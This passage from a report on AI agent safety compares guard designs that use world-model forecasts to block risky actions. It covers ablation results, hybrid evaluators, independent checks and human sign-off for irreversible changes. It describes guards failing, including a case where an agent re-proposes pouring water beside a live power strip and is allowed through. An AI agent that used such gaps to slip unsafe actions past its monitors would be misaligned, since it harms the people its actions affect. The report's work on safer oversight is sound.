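#### What happened when the forecasts were wrong

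The researchers changed the content of forecasts to test whether agents use it. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks.

| What the system received | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal risk judgement with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the environment | 84.7 | 78.3 |

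Safety improved even when the explanation was useless. Four of the five changes left the original risk judgement in place, so the guard could still block the same kinds of action. The result therefore does not show that the forecasts themselves were useless. The useful explanation may have helped the agent find another way to finish, since completion fell by 10.5 points without it.

The reversed forecast differs because it also changed the risk judgement. The agent probably scored high on safety because it rarely acted and so had few chances to break a rule.

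Together, these results mean that a better safety score is not enough to show that forecasting works. Researchers could test the forecasts more directly by blocking actions at random, at the same rate as the normal guard. If safety improved just as much, the forecasts would be adding little beyond the effect of blocking that many actions.

The pattern also varied between models. Missing, unrelated or damaged explanations raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score compared with normal forecasts but lowered Gemini-3.7-Flash's.

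Better information about the next step did not solve the problem either. Qwen's safety score was about the same when each action was tried in a copy of the environment as when it used the normal forecast. One household case with the normal forecast shows how a correct warning can fail. The guard blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off. The agent tried to, but the simulation did not allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model gave the action a lower risk score and the guard allowed it, although the strip was still on.

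### Separate evaluators that use one world model

A hybrid design gives separate evaluators access to the same world model. They ask it different questions and apply their own rules to the answers:

| Evaluator | Question for the world model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Will any recent financial records disappear? | Block if the answer is yes or unknown |
| Value | What will each option save or lose? | Prefer the highest expected value |
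| Risk | What happens in the worst 5% of cases? | Block if the average loss exceeds $50,000 |
| Escalation | Can anyone undo the result, and how uncertain is it? | Ask a person if the action is irreversible and the uncertainty is high |

This resolves the contradiction about recoverable copies. If the model shows that the provider keeps none, the value evaluator still finds a gain of $2,000, but the risk evaluator finds the $74,000 average loss and blocks the deletion. The hybrid can also catch the delayed deletion in cheap storage if the model includes the 30-day setting. Because the rules remain separate, a large saving cannot offset a broken retention rule.

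The false 0.4% estimate would still mislead both the value and risk evaluators, and both would miss a lawsuit that the model leaves out. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) argues more generally that a world model is useful only insofar as it matches the real environment, whether agents use it to choose actions or to check them.

The evaluators might also use a good world model badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions. Most models, apart from the GPT-5 family, did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some agents rarely used the simulations, and others misread the results. Those agents are now old, and they were choosing their own actions, not evaluating another agent's. But *JANUS* also worked much worse when its forecasting and judging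 were trained separately, so a company should not assume that existing evaluators will work well with a new world model.

#### Keeping one check outside the model

The simplest protection is to let at least one evaluator with a veto gather evidence without using the world model. For example, it could open the backups, count the copies and check the legal department's current list of cases. If errors in the model caused the other evaluators to miss 10% of harmful deletions, and the independent evaluator caught half of those, the system would miss 5%.

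A cybersecurity system described in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) has a similar safeguard. It tries each response to an attack in a simulated copy of the network, which can reveal, for instance, that isolating a server would cut off everyone else. On its own, the system can take only reversible actions, and a person must authorise any permanent change. This rule protects the network even if the simulation is wrong, provided the system correctly classifies actions as reversible or permanent.

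The system in *POLAR* derives both a hard block and an estimate of loss from one description of what each tool does. This keeps the two checks consistent, but an error in the description could make both wrong. For example, if the description lists a permanent delete command as reversible, the block will fail and the estimated loss may be too low.

The company can also measure how wrong the world model tends to be. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating a model's prediction error during use and adjusting its safety estimates to reduce overconfidence. Measuring the error is easiest when outcomes are known quickly. In the backup example, the risk evaluator should block deletion if the chance of a loss is above 1.4%. Ruling out a higher chance with 95% confidence would take 213 comparable cases without a loss, and the company might have to wait years to learn the outcome of each one.

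### Conditions that favour each design

Separate evaluators are the better choice when they can check the important facts directly and have different sources of evidence. They also suit new or rare actions, which have too few past results to test a world model. The company should still require each evaluator to state the facts it assumes, so that code or a person can compare these assumptions before combining the verdicts.

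A shared world model is more useful when harm develops over many steps, several agents change the same system, and forecasts can be tested often. Software updates are a good example, because a company can run them in a copy of its system and compare the predictions with what happens. The model needs to take little enough compute to run on every relevant action, and someone has to keep it up to date.

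The hybrid makes sense when those conditions hold but a single error could cause irreversible harm. It needs at least one evaluator that can block an action without relying on the model. For the old backups, a small model of the copies, storage settings and costs would probably be enough, alongside a date check in code and an evaluator that opens the files. The company has little reason to build a larger model because it can move the backups to cheap storage and keep almost all of the saving.
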